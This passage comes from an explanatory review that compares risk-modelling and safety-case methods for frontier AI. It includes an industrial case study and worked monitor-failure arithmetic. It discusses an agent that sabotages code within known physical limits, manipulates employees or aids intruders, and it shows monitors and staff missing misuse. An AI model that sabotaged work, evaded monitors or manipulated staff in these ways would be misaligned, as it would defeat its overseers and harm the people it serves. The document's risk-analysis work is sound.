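Splitting the claim makes it easier to test. The team's case includes code reviews to catch sabotage and physical limits on the robots that software can't override. Suppose each fails to stop a dangerous piece of code 1 time in 200. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 40,000, and RobotCorp could support each 1-in-200 figure with about 600 failure-free trials. But independence is a bad assumption if the agent knows the physical limits and writes code that does damage within them. The team made a similar point about the code reviews, which need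 several safeguards that don't all fail for the same reason.

The team had hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case, as engineers often do with a supplier's safety case for a component. They decided it wasn't good enough, partly because it had unresolved defeaters. Its threshold for severe harm was also far above RobotCorp's $10 million, and it relied on oversight inside Google that RobotCorp wouldn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply each model with a safety case that states the conditions the customer has to meet.

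The search for defeaters changed the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more safeguards and gather more evidence. This was sensible because most of the evidence didn't exist yet. But the team did not compare the cost of that work with the benefits of using the agent. That comparison is a value-of-information question, and answering it requires a decision tree as well as an argument.

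### Risk bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the probabilities but makes them coarser. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a band, such as one covering a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues think fault trees alone are not enough for AI. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. An AI system may also fail in new ways, for example by achieving its objective in a way its designers didn't foresee.

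Their method favours breadth over detail, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors go through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can connect to and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest level it could plausibly reach while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm would become possible. They also consider harm from a system doing something dangerous well or something useful badly.

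Bands reflect uncertainty, but they are sometimes too coarse for a decision. In the invented release decision, vetted release had a risk of 1 in 5,000, general release had a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the limit was 1 in 2,000. A band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would contain all three figures. Bands work better when the risk is far above or far below the limit.

The categories in this method overlap on purpose so that assessors are less likely to miss something. The branches of an event tree must be mutually exclusive, so anyone who adds up the bands has to check for harms that appear twice. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and think more detailed models could build on it, although Wisakanto is one of their co-authors.

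### Accidents in which nothing fails

Analysts mostly use event trees and fault trees to find things that break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, also covers harm from parts that all work as intended.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with instructions going down and feedback coming back up. For each instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller:

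- failed to give it,
- gave it when it was unsafe,
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stopped it too soon or kept it going too long.

Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do this, often because its picture of the system is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system was too full. The Reactor Safety Study had no such sequence, but an analyst using STPA would routinely ask what happens if the operators cut the cooling too soon. It is easier, though, to pick out the right question after the accident.

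The earlier malware example shows how this could affect an AI developer. With 10% of requests getting past the model, a monitor that missed 20% of those and staff who were too late for 5% of the rest, 2.4% of attempts succeeded. Now suppose the developer makes the monitor more sensitive and it misses only 10%. If nothing else changes, the success rate falls:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5%

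But a more sensitive monitor also sends more false alarms. If staff fall behind and are now too late 30% of the time, the success rate rises:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 3.7%

The monitor works as designed and the staff work as fast as before, but the change has made the system less safe. An STPA analyst would look for this problem by asking what could make the staff act too late, and could then set a requirement, such as a limit on the number of alerts per person. The event tree can show how much the delay matters, but only if somebody thinks to change the 5%.

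STPA doesn't produce a probability, so it can't show whether a release is within a risk threshold. It also depends on a good diagram of the system. DeepMind's reviewers wanted such a diagram but didn't get one, so they drew their own. It had 11 components, including the model's tools, its memory and the people who check its work. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the 11, the model itself.

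### Comparing the methods

A developer can combine these methods, since each is weak where another is strong:

| Method | Completeness | Dependence | Use of numbers | Ease of review | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and fault trees | Miss unlisted routes, unless a residual branch covers them | Good if each probability is conditional on earlier steps | A probability on every branch | Easy to check the arithmetic, hard to check the inputs | Direct: compare the total with a threshold |
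| Argument trees (GSN or CAE) | A side-claim states that the list is complete, and somebody has to defend it | Easy to miss when two claims share evidence | Optional | Reasons are visible, but large diagrams are hard to follow | Support a claim that the developer chose in advance |
| Assurance 2.0 | Reviewers search for defeaters | Adding doubts gives a safe limit | Optional, usually for confidence | Thorough but slow: about four person-months for DeepMind's case | Approve only after resolving or accepting every serious doubt |
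| Risk bands | Broad, with prompts for each feature of the system | Assessors look for interactions, but categories overlap | Ranges, such as factors of ten | Easy to read the report card, harder to check the judgements behind it | Clear only when the risk is far from the limit |
| STPA | Systematic within the diagram, including harm without failures | Its main strength | None | Needs a detailed diagram and expert reviewers | Produces safety requirements, not a verdict |

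Bayesian networks are similar to event trees in this comparison but handle dependence better, at the cost of many more estimates.

All five methods depend on people listing the right things. Assurance 2.0 has an advantage here because outsiders look for gaps. In a separate study within the 12-week trial, the RobotCorp team compared its safety case with official British guidance on insider threats and found several gaps. For example, the case omitted the possibility that the agent might manipulate employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

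### Where risk models belong in a safety case

Safety engineers have criticised frontier AI safety cases for starting in the wrong place. Feakins and colleagues think the developer should first identify hazards, assess and reduce the risk from each, and decide who accepts the remaining risk. The safety case then explains and defends that work. Without that work, they warn, the safety case may provide only "paper safety", where a system is safe in its documents but not necessarily in practice.

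They also object to one step in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, and support this with evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case and respond, but they give no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The objection is fair, because a monitoring plan shows how a developer would learn about a new kind of attack but doesn't show that none will occur.

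*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises frontier safety cases for considering a model's capabilities apart from the setting where people use it. It proposes combining arguments about the model, the wider system and the ethical trade-offs. For instance, the safety of an AI system that recommends sepsis treatment in a hospital depends on the patients and staff as well as the model. Habli also co-wrote Feakins's paper, so the two papers' criticisms are not independent.

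The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe every setting in advance, so customers such as RobotCorp have to describe some of them. But the developer can describe its own release, including who gets access, which safeguards apply and how staff respond to misuse.

Touzet and colleagues, who study risk modelling, agree with the safety engineers that a safety case needs to be based on a risk analysis. They disagree more about using numbers. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and their example, a GSN argument about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, has no probabilities. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical threshold for similar reasons.

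The invented release decision shows what a risk model can add. The top claim would be that vetted release keeps the risk below 1 in 2,000, and the event tree's estimate of 1 in 5,000 would be part of the evidence. Other claims would support the list of branches and the main probabilities, including the 2% chance that the safeguards fail. If a reviewer had reason to doubt the 2%, an argument tree alone would show only that the top claim was in doubt. With the event tree, the developer could calculate that the claim holds as long as the chance of failure is below 5%, and ask the reviewer whether the problem could raise it that far.
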